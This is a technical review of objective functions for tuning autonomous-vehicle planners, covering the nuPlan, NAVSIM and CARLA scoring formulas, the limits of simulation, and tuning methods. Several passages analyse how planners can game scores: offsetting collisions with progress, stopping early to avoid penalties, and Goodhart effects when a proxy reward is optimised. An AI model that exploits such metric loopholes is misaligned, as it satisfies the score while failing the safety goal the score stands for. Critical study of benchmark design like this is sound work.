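# Objective functions for tuning autonomous vehicle planners, and how well the results transfer from simulation

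## How a planner is tuned

An autonomous vehicle runs several pieces of software in sequence. Perception software uses cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to work out what surrounds the car, and prediction software estimates where other road users will go. The planner chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds, and the controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers use the term "ego vehicle" for the car whose planner they are testing, to distinguish it from the traffic around it.

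*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers: route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning (where the car should be at each moment). Route planning is a mature commercial technology. The other two layers are harder, partly because their goals conflict. A longer gap behind a lorry is safer but leaves room for other cars to cut in, and gentle braking is more comfortable but has to start earlier.

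Developers settle these trade-offs by tuning the planner: they change its parameters, or the weights of a learned model, until some measure of its driving improves. They do most of this in simulation, because road tests are slow and expensive and a bad setting can cause a crash. The result therefore depends on the measure they choose and on how closely the simulated car and traffic resemble real ones.

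### The tuning loop

Tuning starts with a planner or controller that has adjustable parameters, such as the gap it keeps or the penalty it puts on hard braking. The developer picks a set of driving situations, say two hundred left turns across traffic, and a simulator runs the software through each one. The records of these runs provide performance measures such as the number of collisions, the distance covered, or the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt). An objective function combines these measures into a single number. An optimiser, which may be a program or a person, uses that number to propose new parameter values, and the simulator runs again.

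*A Learning-Based Tune-Free Control Framework for Large Scale Autonomous Driving System Deployment* (2020) describes a system that the Chinese technology company Baidu built to tune its vehicle controllers. Cloud computers test tens of candidate settings in parallel across thousands of scenarios, running the full driving software from perception to control. A grading program computes up to 41 measures from the records. The optimiser then fits a statistical model to the grades so far and uses it to predict grades for untried settings, each with a margin of uncertainty. It next tries settings where the predicted grade is good or where the uncertainty is large enough that the result could beat the prediction. This method, called Bayesian optimisation, suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of work. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) estimates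 that judging a single set of parameters for Baidu's planner took thousands of scenarios or more, in road tests as well as simulation.

A newer kind of optimiser takes requests in plain language. In *PlannerForge* (2026), a user types a request, such as giving more weight to the distance from obstacles, and a large language model rewrites the planner's configuration file to match. The user can then test the new setting on a batch of scenarios. Part of the objective function is the user's unwritten judgement, which is quick to change but hard for anyone else to check.

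### Reward, cost, score and utility

A conventional planner has an objective function of its own. At each planning step, it looks for the trajectory with the lowest cost, which is a sum of penalties for things like jerk, distance from the lane centre and closeness to obstacles. Hu and colleagues write this as minimising a sum of costs over the next N time steps, while requiring the trajectory to obey the car's dynamics, keep speed and steering within limits, and stay out of space that other objects occupy. Developers often tune the weights on those penalties.

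Tuning a planner involves one optimisation inside another. As the car drives, the planner repeatedly minimises its cost using fixed weights. The developer changes those weights offline to improve a different number, which summarises whole drives. In *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), the inner cost is the one minimised by a planner that sets the car's lateral position on the road, and the outer cost is the gap between the resulting driving and a recording of the driving the developers wanted.

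The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because different fields have named nearly the same thing separately. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, line the terms up. In reinforcement learning each time step earns a reward R, and the rewards over a whole drive τ add up to its return:

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here s is the situation and a is the action the planner took in it. The figure of merit for the planner is the expected value of G over all the drives it might produce. Researchers in motion planning and control theory flip the sign, call the quantity a cost, and minimize it. Utility theorists call G a utility, and benchmark designers usually call it a score. These terms don't always mean exactly the same thing. In evolutionary algorithms, for example, "fitness" may mean the average over the drives actually run, whereas the expected value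 of G covers every drive that could happen. A tuner has only the drives it ran, which will probably not include a crash that happens once in a million kilometres.

### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

A planner built on a neural network has too many weights to set by hand, so developers tune it by training. Imitation learning trains it to reproduce recorded human or expert driving. Given thousands of recordings of drivers slowing for a zebra crossing, the network learns to slow for one too. In Hu and colleagues' formal version, training raises the total log-probability that the planner assigns to the expert's action in each recorded situation. This objective has no term for collisions or comfort, so they affect the planner only as far as the recorded drivers cared about them.

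Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error to collect more reward. The planner approaches the simulated crossing at many speeds, gains reward for progress, loses it for hitting someone, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most. This takes a great deal of driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) used 300 million samples of experience in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which is practical only because no real car or pedestrian is involved. Some developers start with imitation and continue with reinforcement learning.

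*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a system with a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that judges the driving. In an inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties that the Critic helps supply. In an outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the revised Driver goes back through the Simulator and a safety review before release. All three components derive from one underlying model, which is efficient, but a blind spot in that model could affect the driving, the simulation and the grading at once. A separate layer on the car checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

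### Open and closed loop, reactive and non-reactive traffic

Open-loop evaluation scores a plan from a recorded situation, and the plan does not affect the planner's next input. Suppose a recording shows a human driving behind a bus, and the planner proposes a path that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb. The test records a small deviation from the human's path, but in the next frame the car is back in the middle of the lane because that is where the human drove it. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner controls the car, so its next plan starts 20 centimetres nearer the kerb. If it keeps drifting, the car ends up on the pavement.

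A common explanation for the weakness of imitation learning is that training is open-loop while driving is closed-loop. Small errors carry the car into situations that the recordings do not contain, where the network has no example to copy. Open-loop tests also hide trade-offs. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that the recording fixes how far the car gets along its route, so no open-loop score can show whether a planner gains safety by driving slowly.

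In a closed-loop simulation, the other traffic can be non-reactive or reactive. Non-reactive traffic replays a recording whatever the ego vehicle does, so if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and drives into it. If the traffic is reactive, the car behind brakes too. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, offer both kinds in the nuPlan benchmark, which they built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. Its reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap ahead. Its pedestrians and cyclists replay their recordings even in the reactive version, because the team found their behaviour too hard to model. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, object that cars driven by the formula respond only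 to the vehicle in front and behave rigidly at junctions. They replaced them with cars driven by a learned model, so reactive simulations differ in how fully their traffic responds.

The two distinctions are independent, but writers sometimes conflate them. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the planner drive through simulated camera views while the surrounding traffic replays real trajectories, so it is closed-loop but non-reactive. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses "open-loop" for simulation with replayed traffic, whether or not the planner is driving. Specialists also disagree about NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the planner commits to one four-second plan and the simulator moves the car along it past replayed traffic. Peng and colleagues list it as closed-loop. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls it open-loop, which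 fits better because the planner never sees where its plan has taken the car.

### A steering gain, tuned twice

A toy example shows how tuning can go wrong. Take a controller with a single parameter, the steering gain k, which sets how sharply the car steers back when it strays from the planned path. A high gain keeps the car close to the path and makes the ride abrupt. Suppose that in simulation the tracking error is 1/k and the jerk is k, and that the developer gives tracking error a weight of w relative to jerk. The objective function to minimise is then

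w/k + k

Its slope is 1 − w/k², which reaches zero at k = √w. With w = 4, the best gain is 2.

Suppose the real car produces twice the simulated jerk, perhaps because its steering motor responds differently. Its cost is then w/k + 2k, which is lowest at k = √(w/2), or about 1.41 when w = 4. The gain tuned in simulation is √2 times that, so it is about 41% too high.

| Gain k | Tracking error | Simulated cost | Cost on the real car |
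|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 1.41 | 0.71 | 4.24 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 9.00 |

On the real car, the setting that was best in simulation gives an objective value of 6.00, only 6% above the minimum of 5.66. The objective changes little near its minimum, so a parameter can be far from its best value with little effect on the total. Passengers would still notice the difference, because they get 41% more jerk than at the best setting, in exchange for closer tracking that they may not care about.

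The fault here lies in the simulator, but the optimiser can return the same wrong gain even with a perfect simulator. If the simulated jerk is exactly right and the developer sets w to 8 when the passengers' priorities correspond to 4, the optimiser returns 2.83 instead of 2, again 41% too high. Nobody could tell from the gain alone which fault had occurred, yet the two need different repairs. Measuring jerk on the road will correct the simulator, but it won't reveal how much jerk people should accept in return for accuracy. The two faults can also cancel. If a developer finds the real car too jerky and halves w, the gain will be exactly right, but it will be wrong again once somebody fixes the simulator.

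Tuning can therefore fail for two separate reasons. The objective function may not describe the driving that people want, and the simulator may not compute that function correctly.

*Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-scale counterpart of the toy example. The team tuned six parameters of a Volkswagen Golf GTI's steering controller to minimise a weighted sum of position error, heading error and steering roughness around an oval track. On the real car, a setting that engineers had found by hand scored 0.351, the setting with the lowest simulated score got 0.282, and the best of 17 settings tried on the car got 0.258. The setting that ranked first in simulation therefore achieved about three-quarters of the largest improvement found, but it was not the best on the car. The best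 setting was the first the team tried on the car, and the optimiser had picked it from simulated results alone. None of the 16 later trials beat it, and five failed to complete the lap. These results come from one car on one track. Engineers who tune by feel may also weigh roughness differently from the formula, which could explain part of the hand-tuned setting's worse score.

Careful measurement of the car can reduce the simulator's error, but the objective function is harder to correct. A better optimiser does not help, because, as Knox and colleagues point out, even a perfect one is only as good as the measure it optimises. It may even make the results worse. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested for this effect in small artificial problems by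 optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell, so the effect is common but not certain. Planners are exposed to it because driving scores designed to compare finished planners are increasingly used as training rewards and to choose between trajectories, as Zhu and colleagues observe.

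## Performance measures and how they are combined into a score

The nuPlan, NAVSIM and CARLA benchmarks score driving on much the same things: collisions, staying on the road, distance from other traffic, progress, comfort and traffic rules. But they set different thresholds and combine the results differently. These choices determine how much safety a planner can give up for speed without its score falling.

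### Collisions and leaving the road

A collision measure has to account for fault, because replayed traffic can drive into an ego vehicle that did nothing wrong. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues therefore count only collisions that could be the ego vehicle's fault, which are those where it hits a stopped road user, something in front of it, or a neighbouring car while changing lane. The measure is 0 if the ego vehicle hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or more than one object such as a cone or barrier. It is 0.5 if the ego vehicle hits only one such object, and 1 if there is no at-fault collision.

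NAVSIM's rules are similar, but *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) also counts the ego vehicle as at fault for side collisions in an intersection. *nuReasoning* (2026), a newer benchmark, counts it as at fault for side contact only if it is straddling lanes or off the road. The same side collision in an intersection can therefore count as the ego vehicle's fault on NAVSIM but not on nuReasoning.

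Under these rules, a planner that brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end crash without losing points. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists this among its limitations. The score also doesn't depend on how severe a collision is, so brushing a pedestrian at walking pace and hitting one at 50 km/h both give 0.

The drivable-area measure is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and car parks marked on the map. nuPlan tolerates 0.3 metres of overhang, according to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), while NAVSIM tolerates none. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that gaps between neighbouring map areas sometimes trigger false failures. The human drivers failed in 3% of NAVSIM's unfiltered scenes, partly because the data overstate the size of the car. The oncoming lane also counts as drivable, so a car on the wrong side of the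 road passes.

### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is meant to catch near misses. It is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and heading. When one is directly behind the other,

TTC = gap / closing speed

so a car doing 20 m/s has 0.9 seconds left when it is 18 metres from a stationary lorry. In NAVSIM, the measure is 0 if TTC falls to 0.9 seconds or less at any point in the four-second drive, and 1 otherwise. nuPlan's version is also pass-or-fail, and it projects the road users up to three seconds ahead.

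Because time to collision is scored with a hard cut-off, a plan that leaves one second to spare gets the same score as one that leaves ten. Li and colleagues found that the cut-off gave their planner nothing to learn from near the threshold, so they trained its scoring module on a graded value that rises until time to collision reaches two seconds.

Time to collision (TTC) also misses some risks because it assumes that speeds stay constant. If the ego vehicle follows two metres behind another car at exactly the same speed, the closing speed is zero and TTC is infinite, even though the vehicles would crash if the car in front braked lightly. Likewise, TTC assumes that a child standing at the kerb will stay there.

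### Progress along the route

A planner could pass every safety test by staying still, so benchmarks also measure how far it travels. nuPlan divides the ego vehicle's progress along the route by the recorded human driver's progress. *Driving is a Game* (2025) states that nuPlan also fails a planner outright in any scene where it covers less than 20% of the human's distance.

NAVSIM compares the ego vehicle's progress with that of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. PDM-Closed is given the true positions of everything around it and searches for a trajectory that gets far without hitting anything or leaving the road. NAVSIM uses the distance it covers as an estimate of the most progress that can be made safely. If that distance is under five metres, as it might be in a queue, NAVSIM does not penalise the planner being tested for standing still.

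Human drivers achieve only 87.5% of this estimate on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. They pass almost all the other checks and score 94.8 out of 100 overall. *FPD-Drive* (2026), a planner trained on these measures, scores 95.5. This is weak evidence that it drives better, because the humans lost nearly all their points for covering less ground than PDM-Closed. A four-second window also rewards progress that doesn't help a passenger, such as hurrying towards a red light.

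### Acceleration and jerk

Comfort measures limit acceleration and jerk (j = da/dt). Li and colleagues list the six quantities that NAVSIM checks: acceleration along the car's direction of travel, acceleration across it, total jerk, jerk along the direction of travel, the rate at which the car turns, and how quickly that rate changes. NAVSIM takes its limits from nuPlan, whose team based them on human driving. Exceeding any limit at any moment reduces the measure from 1 to 0.

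Hardly any planner breaches the comfort limits. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared eight planners and found comfort scores of 99.9% or higher for all of them. *NAVSIM* interpreted such results as a sign that planners learn smooth driving naturally by imitating people. Li and colleagues instead attribute them to the test, which passes almost any trajectory. It checks only the planned motion and ignores what the car was doing just before, so it misses any jolt between the two. Their explanation seems better because it also applies to the many candidate trajectories that a planner would reject.

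### Traffic rules

nuPlan checks two traffic rules. For driving direction, it measures how far the car travels against the traffic within one second: more than 2 metres halves the score and more than 6 metres reduces it to zero. For speed, the measure starts at 1 and falls with the size and duration of the excess.

Neither nuPlan nor the original NAVSIM score checks red lights or stop signs, so a planner can run a red light and still get a full score if the junction is clear. One reason is that nobody recorded the lights directly. Karnchanachari and colleagues inferred them from traffic, taking moving cars as a sign of green and waiting cars as a sign of red. In a hand-labelled sample, this was correct for 68.7% of visible lights. When Dauner and colleagues tried to add a red-light test to NAVSIM, it frequently flagged human drivers for violations they had not committed, so the team left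 it out. The CARLA simulator does not have this problem because it controls its own lights.

### Distance from a recorded human path

An older way to judge a plan is to measure how far it strays from what a human driver did. If p̂ₜ is the planned position at step t and pₜ the recorded one, the average and final displacement errors over T steps are

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

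nuPlan's open-loop score averages these errors over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds and allows up to 8 metres. It applies a similar test to the car's heading, with a limit of 0.8 radians. A plan counts as a miss if it is ever more than 6, 8 or 16 metres from the human's path within the three horizons. If more than 30% of plans miss, the whole score is zero.

A plan's distance from the human driver's recorded path is a poor measure of its safety. Suppose the driver overtook a cyclist with a metre to spare. A plan that passes a metre closer would hit the cyclist, yet its error would be much smaller than that of a plan that waits safely behind. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to training planners on a single recorded path.

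Many recorded scenes are also so easy that a planner can match the human without any information about the road. In nuScenes, a common dataset for this test, about 75% of scenes involve simple straight driving. *NAVSIM* cites a network that achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes using only the car's own motion. The ranking of nuPlan's baselines depends on the measure. A learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 for closeness to the human, against 0.30 for a simple car-following rule, but the rule did better in closed loop, scoring 0.73 against 0.68 with non-reactive traffic.

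### Weighted averages and gates

A weighted average lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another, at a rate fixed by the weights. If progress has a weight of 5 and comfort a weight of 2, an extra 0.4 on the progress score makes up for a failed comfort test. This is reasonable for comfort but much less so for collisions, because driving farther could then make up for hitting someone.

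A gate is a term that multiplies the whole score. If the collision gate is 0, the scene scores 0 however smooth or quick the drive was. But a gate discards detail. A scene where a corner of the vehicle crosses the road edge by a centimetre gets the same zero as a head-on crash, and the developer can't tell from the total which happened.

nuPlan's closed-loop score uses both methods. For each scene,

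Score = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SL + 2·C) / 16

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, DDC for driving-direction compliance and MP for making progress (the 20% test). Inside the brackets, EP is ego progress, SL is speed-limit compliance and C is comfort. The benchmark averages the result over all scenes. Descriptions of the formula vary. *More Than Meets the Eye?*, for example, leaves driving direction out of the gates.

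Karnchanachari and colleagues call this formula an initial proposal, hand-tuned for their dataset and simulator. They based the thresholds on legal requirements and ordinary human driving. They found that the formula favours conservative driving, since a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one designed to drive like a person.

### PDMS

The Predictive Driver Model Score is NAVSIM's simplified version of the nuPlan formula:

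PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The name comes from PDM-Closed, which used a scoring function of this kind to choose between its own candidate trajectories. A function designed to do well in the 2023 nuPlan competition thus became the standard for judging other planners. *NAVSIM* took the weights of 5, 5 and 2 from the same planner and competition. It defends them by reporting that the top three entries in its 2024 challenge kept their ranks when all three terms counted equally. This shows that the ranking of those finished planners was stable, but not that planners tuned with different weights would drive the same way.

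Take two plans for the same scene. The cautious one achieves 0.8 of the possible progress and passes everything else, so its score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. The bold one makes full progress but fails the TTC test, so its score is (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.583. Within a single scene, the formula is firmly on the side of caution. The bold plan ties with a car that passes the other tests and doesn't move at all, since that also gets 7/12. (In nuPlan, the 20% test would reduce the motionless car's score to zero.)

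Because the score is averaged over many scenes, small gains in progress can offset occasional near-collisions. If a planner passes the gates, raising its mean progress by 0.01 adds 5 × 0.01/12, or about 0.004, to its mean score, and failing TTC in an extra 1% of scenes subtracts the same amount. Since each scene lasts four seconds, that is one extra near-collision in less than seven minutes of driving, although NAVSIM picks difficult scenes.

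The gates have the same problem. Suppose that a planner achieves 0.8 progress in every scene and passes everything else, so it scores 0.917. If it starts to cause fatal collisions in 1% of scenes, its score falls by 0.009, but it can recover the loss by raising progress to about 0.822 in the remaining scenes. A gate prevents a planner from offsetting a collision with better performance in the same scene, but averaging over scenes lets it offset the collision with gains in other scenes. A collision also lowers the mean only about twice as much as a near miss.

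An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the trade-off in a real planner. Their system generates 60 candidate trajectories and picks the one with the best predicted score. When they tripled the weight on TTC in that predicted score, the share of scenes with a TTC failure (a near miss) fell by more than a quarter, from 4.0% to 2.9%, and the collision measure improved slightly. But progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0, and PDMS, which they still computed with the official weights, fell from 92.8 to 92.6.

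*S2Planner* (2026) warns that readers can't check such trade-offs by putting published averages into the formula. For TransFuser, a baseline planner in *NAVSIM*, the averages are 97.7 for collisions, 92.8 for drivable area, 92.8 for TTC, 100 for comfort and 79.2 for progress. Combining them gives 80.1, but the true PDMS is 84.0, because the same scenes tend to fail several tests at once and a product of averages counts those failures more than once.

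The score also depends heavily on the choice of scenes. A planner that holds its speed and heading scores 78.7 on NAVSIM's unfiltered recordings, where most scenes are easy. *NAVSIM* removed the scenes in which that planner scored above 80 and those in which the human driver scored below 80. On the remaining training scenes, the planner scores 22.4.

### EPDMS

PDMS lets a car drive in the oncoming lane, run a red light or straddle two lanes without penalty, so long as it stays on the road and hits nothing. The NAVSIM team had known about some of these gaps from the start. Dauner and colleagues had programmed tests for driving direction and speed limits, but left them out of the first competition because of technical faults or because they made little difference. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use an extended score that closes most of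 the gaps:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Traffic-light compliance (TLC) is 0 if any part of the car enters an area controlled by a red light. Lane keeping (LK), which ignores intersections, is 0 if the car stays too far from the lane centre for too long. Two new terms replace the old comfort test. History comfort (HC) includes the 1.5 seconds before the plan begins, so a jolt at the start of the plan now counts. Extended comfort (EC) compares plans made at successive moments and fails the planner if they differ too much. Where there is no earlier plan to compare, the benchmark drops EC and divides by 14.

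The new comfort terms detected a fault that the old one had missed. On a difficult test set called navhard, PDM-Closed passed the drivable-area test in 98.8% of initial scenes but extended comfort in only 36.0%. However, each added term reduces the others' share of the score, so a TTC failure now removes 5/16 of the points instead of 5/12. The bold plan from the earlier example would score 0.688 if it passed the new tests, up from 0.583. Progress and TTC still have equal weight, so a gain in one still offsets an equal loss in the other.

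Cao and colleagues also added a filter so that the planner is not penalised on any test that the human driver failed in the same scene. The driver may have had a good reason to break a rule, such as crossing into the opposite lane to get round a parked van, and without the filter a planner would lose points for doing the same. The data may also be wrong, as with the imaginary red-light offences.

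The filter is blunt because it replaces the planner's mark for the whole test with a 1. If the human's car seemed to overhang the road edge by a few centimetres, a planner that drives along the pavement in that scene still passes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving is not always safe. A stricter version could excuse only violations no larger than the human's, but the designers would have to define the size of a violation for each test.

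On navhard, the planner is scored in two stages. The first score, s₁, is for a four-second drive from the human driver's position. The planner then drives for another four seconds from each of a set of nearby positions, using artificial camera views. The second score, s₂, averages the results from these positions, giving most weight to those closest to where the planner's first drive ended. The final score is s₁ × s₂, so a planner must do well both from the human's position and after its own errors. This makes scores much lower. The planner from *CLOVER* gets an EPDMS of 90.4 on NAVSIM's standard scenes and 48.3 on navhard, so an EPDMS is hard to interpret without knowing the test set.

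### The CARLA driving score

CARLA lets a planner drive whole routes, and its main score has no weighted average at all. For each route,

Driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The benchmark then averages over routes. Distance driven off the road does not count towards the score. Comfort does not appear in the formula, so a planner can lurch from one end of the route to the other without losing a point.

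There are two versions of the penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies one factor for every infraction, P = Π pⱼ^nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds up coefficients instead:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

| Infraction | Factor p (2.0) | Coefficient c (2.1) | P after one infraction (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
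| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Taking over four minutes to pass a blocked scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving much slower than traffic (worst case) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

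CARLA ranks infractions by severity but gives no reason for the specific penalty values, which imply some odd trade-offs. Suppose a car has driven half its route cleanly when a pedestrian steps out. It scores 50 whether it hits the pedestrian and finishes the route (100 × 0.5) or stops and never moves again (50 × 1).

The rules for stationary cars do not break this tie. The simulator ends the route if the car does nothing for 180 seconds or if the route takes too long, but neither event has its own penalty. The penalty for slow driving applies only when the car completes another quarter of the route, so a parked car never receives it. A blocked scenario can add a timeout penalty after four minutes and reduce the 50 to about 35, but a car that stops as the scenario begins would normally reach the 180-second limit first.

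Waiting for the pedestrian and then finishing the route scores best, at 100 points. The tie matters for planners that can't do this reliably, because it affects which bad behaviour tuning will favour. A car that stops for good before the halfway point scores less than one that hits the pedestrian and finishes. For example, stopping at 30% of the route gets 30 points, while hitting the pedestrian and finishing gets 50.

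Version 2.0 had a related weakness. CARLA announced in 2025 that entrants had learned to end the simulation early, because driving on risked losing more in penalties than it gained in distance. For example, a planner that hits vehicles at a steady rate of four per full route scores about 100 · x · 0.6^(4x) after completing a fraction x of the route. Its score is highest, at 18, if it stops about halfway (x = 0.49), whereas finishing the route gives only 13.

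Under the new formula, the same planner's score is 100x/(1 + 2.8x), which rises throughout the route and reaches 26 at the end. The change therefore removes the incentive to stop early when infractions are spread evenly. It also gives repeat infractions a smaller penalty. Hitting a second pedestrian used to halve the score again, but now reduces it by a third. As a result, a car that has already hit one pedestrian scores higher by hitting another and finishing the route than by stopping for good, unless it has already completed two-thirds of the route. Under the old formula, that threshold was half.

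How a score treats slow driving can matter as much as how it treats crashes. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA, uses the multiplied penalties, and researchers report its driving score under two protocols. One includes the factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly. The other counts slow driving in a separate efficiency measure and relaxes the time limit. Wang and colleagues note that the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

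## Tuning the parameters of conventional planners and controllers

A conventional planner or controller has few enough parameters to list on one page. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a planner with six tunable weights, which set the penalties for straying from the reference path, departing from the desired speed, turning the wheels sharply, changing the steering quickly, accelerating or braking hard, and risking a collision.

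Even a list this short is hard to tune by hand. When a planner picks the lowest-cost trajectory, only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all the weights doubles every trajectory's cost without changing which is lowest. Raising the weight on speed therefore makes every other penalty relatively weaker, so a car tuned to keep up with traffic may also corner more abruptly. Fan and colleagues also say that engineers usually begin with simple scenarios and add parameters when a harder one goes badly, which slows the next round of tuning.

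Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a large language model to tune the weights. A passenger says something like "I am feeling dizzy", the model proposes a whole number from 1 to 10 for each weight, and the passenger approves a plain description of the change before it takes effect. Trajectories with an estimated collision probability above 5% incur a very large fixed penalty, which the model cannot change. This limits how much a request for speed can reduce safety, provided the estimate is good. The team tested the system only in simulation.

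### Learning the weights from human driving

Another way to choose the weights is to infer them from human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a driver is minimising an unknown objective function, and it looks for weights that give the driver's choices a lower score than the alternatives. If drivers regularly slow down well before a bend, for example, the weights should penalise late, hard braking. The standard method finds the best driving under the current weights, compares it with the human's, adjusts the weights and repeats. This takes a lot of computing, because every adjustment requires solving the whole driving problem again.

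In 2018, Fan and colleagues found a cheaper method for Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. They generated random trajectories for each recorded situation and trained a cost function to rank the human's trajectory ahead of them. If y is the cost of the human's trajectory minus the cost of a random one, the training loss is

L(y) = y if y ≥ 0, and 0.05·y if y < 0

A wrong ranking therefore adds its full margin to the loss, while widening the margin of a correct ranking brings only a small benefit.

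The method only compares pairs of trajectories from the same situation. Braking that is normal in a crowded street would be strange on an empty motorway, so a method that pools all situations may learn to distinguish roads instead of good and bad driving. To test this, the team trained a second cost function to tell human trajectories from random ones across all situations. In more than 3,400 simulated cases, planners using either function had no collisions, but the planner trained on paired comparisons stayed within the limit on forward jerk 97.8% of the time, against 71.2% for the planner using the second function.

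The training data came from about 1,000 hours of expert driving. Baidu then drove more than 25,000 miles on roads with the tuned planner between April and July 2018. Fan and colleagues describe its performance as good but give no figures. The results support comparing trajectories within a situation, but without a comparison to a hand-tuned cost function, they don't show that the method tunes a planner better than an engineer does.

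A more direct approach is to make the planner reproduce a recorded drive. In *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, three BMW engineers tuned the five weights of a lane-keeping planner. On a test track, a driver took a right-hand bend at about 90 km/h, slowed to about 60 km/h and entered a tight left-hand bend. The objective to minimise was

J = Σ (Δd² + Δθ² + Δκ² + Δκ̇²)

where each Δ is a difference between the simulated and recorded drives: in distance from the lane centre (d), heading (θ), curvature of the path (κ) and the rate at which the curvature changes (κ̇).

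The engineers compared three optimisers. Gradient descent estimates how a small change in each weight affects J, then adjusts the weights to reduce J. A Kalman filter treats the weights as hidden quantities and updates its estimates of them and of the car's motion at each moment of the recording. Maximum likelihood searches for the weights that make the recording most probable, given assumptions about noise.

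| Weights from | Weight on distance | Weight on heading | Weight on curvature | J | Curvature mismatch (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tuning | 3.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 34.9 | 1.31 |
| Gradient descent | 9.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 29.6 | 1.61 |
| Kalman filter | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 32.0 | 1.05 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.93 | 1.64 | 0.01 | 28.2 | 1.71 |

Maximum likelihood reduced J the most, by 19%, but J almost entirely measures distance from the lane centre. The formula adds squared metres to squared radians without rescaling them, so heading contributes less than 0.1% of the hand-tuned total and curvature far less than that. As a result, the weights with the lowest J match the driver's curvature 31% worse than the hand-tuned weights. The Kalman filter has the highest J of the three optimisers, but it is the only one that improved distance, heading and curvature together. Passengers feel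 curvature as a sideways force, so they might well prefer its result.

The planner's design also limits how closely it can resemble the driver. In the left-hand bend, the driver cut the corner, moving up to 45 cm from the lane centre. The tuned planner stayed much closer to the centre because its cost function penalises any distance from it. Changing the weights can reduce that penalty but can't reward cutting the corner. The engineers tuned and evaluated the planner on the same recording, and they don't report a drive with the new weights.

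When the objective is to resemble recorded human driving, developers don't have to decide how much lane error to accept for a gentler turn. They still have to choose the driver, the roads and the scale for measuring differences. The objective also counts every departure from the recording as an error, even where the planner drives better than the person did. Inverse reinforcement learning is more flexible because it learns what to penalise and can apply those penalties on roads that nobody recorded. But Fan and colleagues' version assumes that human driving ranks near the top of possible trajectories. Random trajectories are often poor, so ranking human driving above them is weak evidence that a cost function can separate good driving from very good driving.

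### Bayesian optimisation

A developer who would rather optimise a score than copy a driver can use Bayesian optimisation. The method needs only the parameter values and the resulting score, so it works even when nobody can write down how one depends on the other. The Apollo controller tuner in *A Learning-Based Tune-Free Control Framework for Large Scale Autonomous Driving System Deployment* gives each setting a weighted sum of grades:

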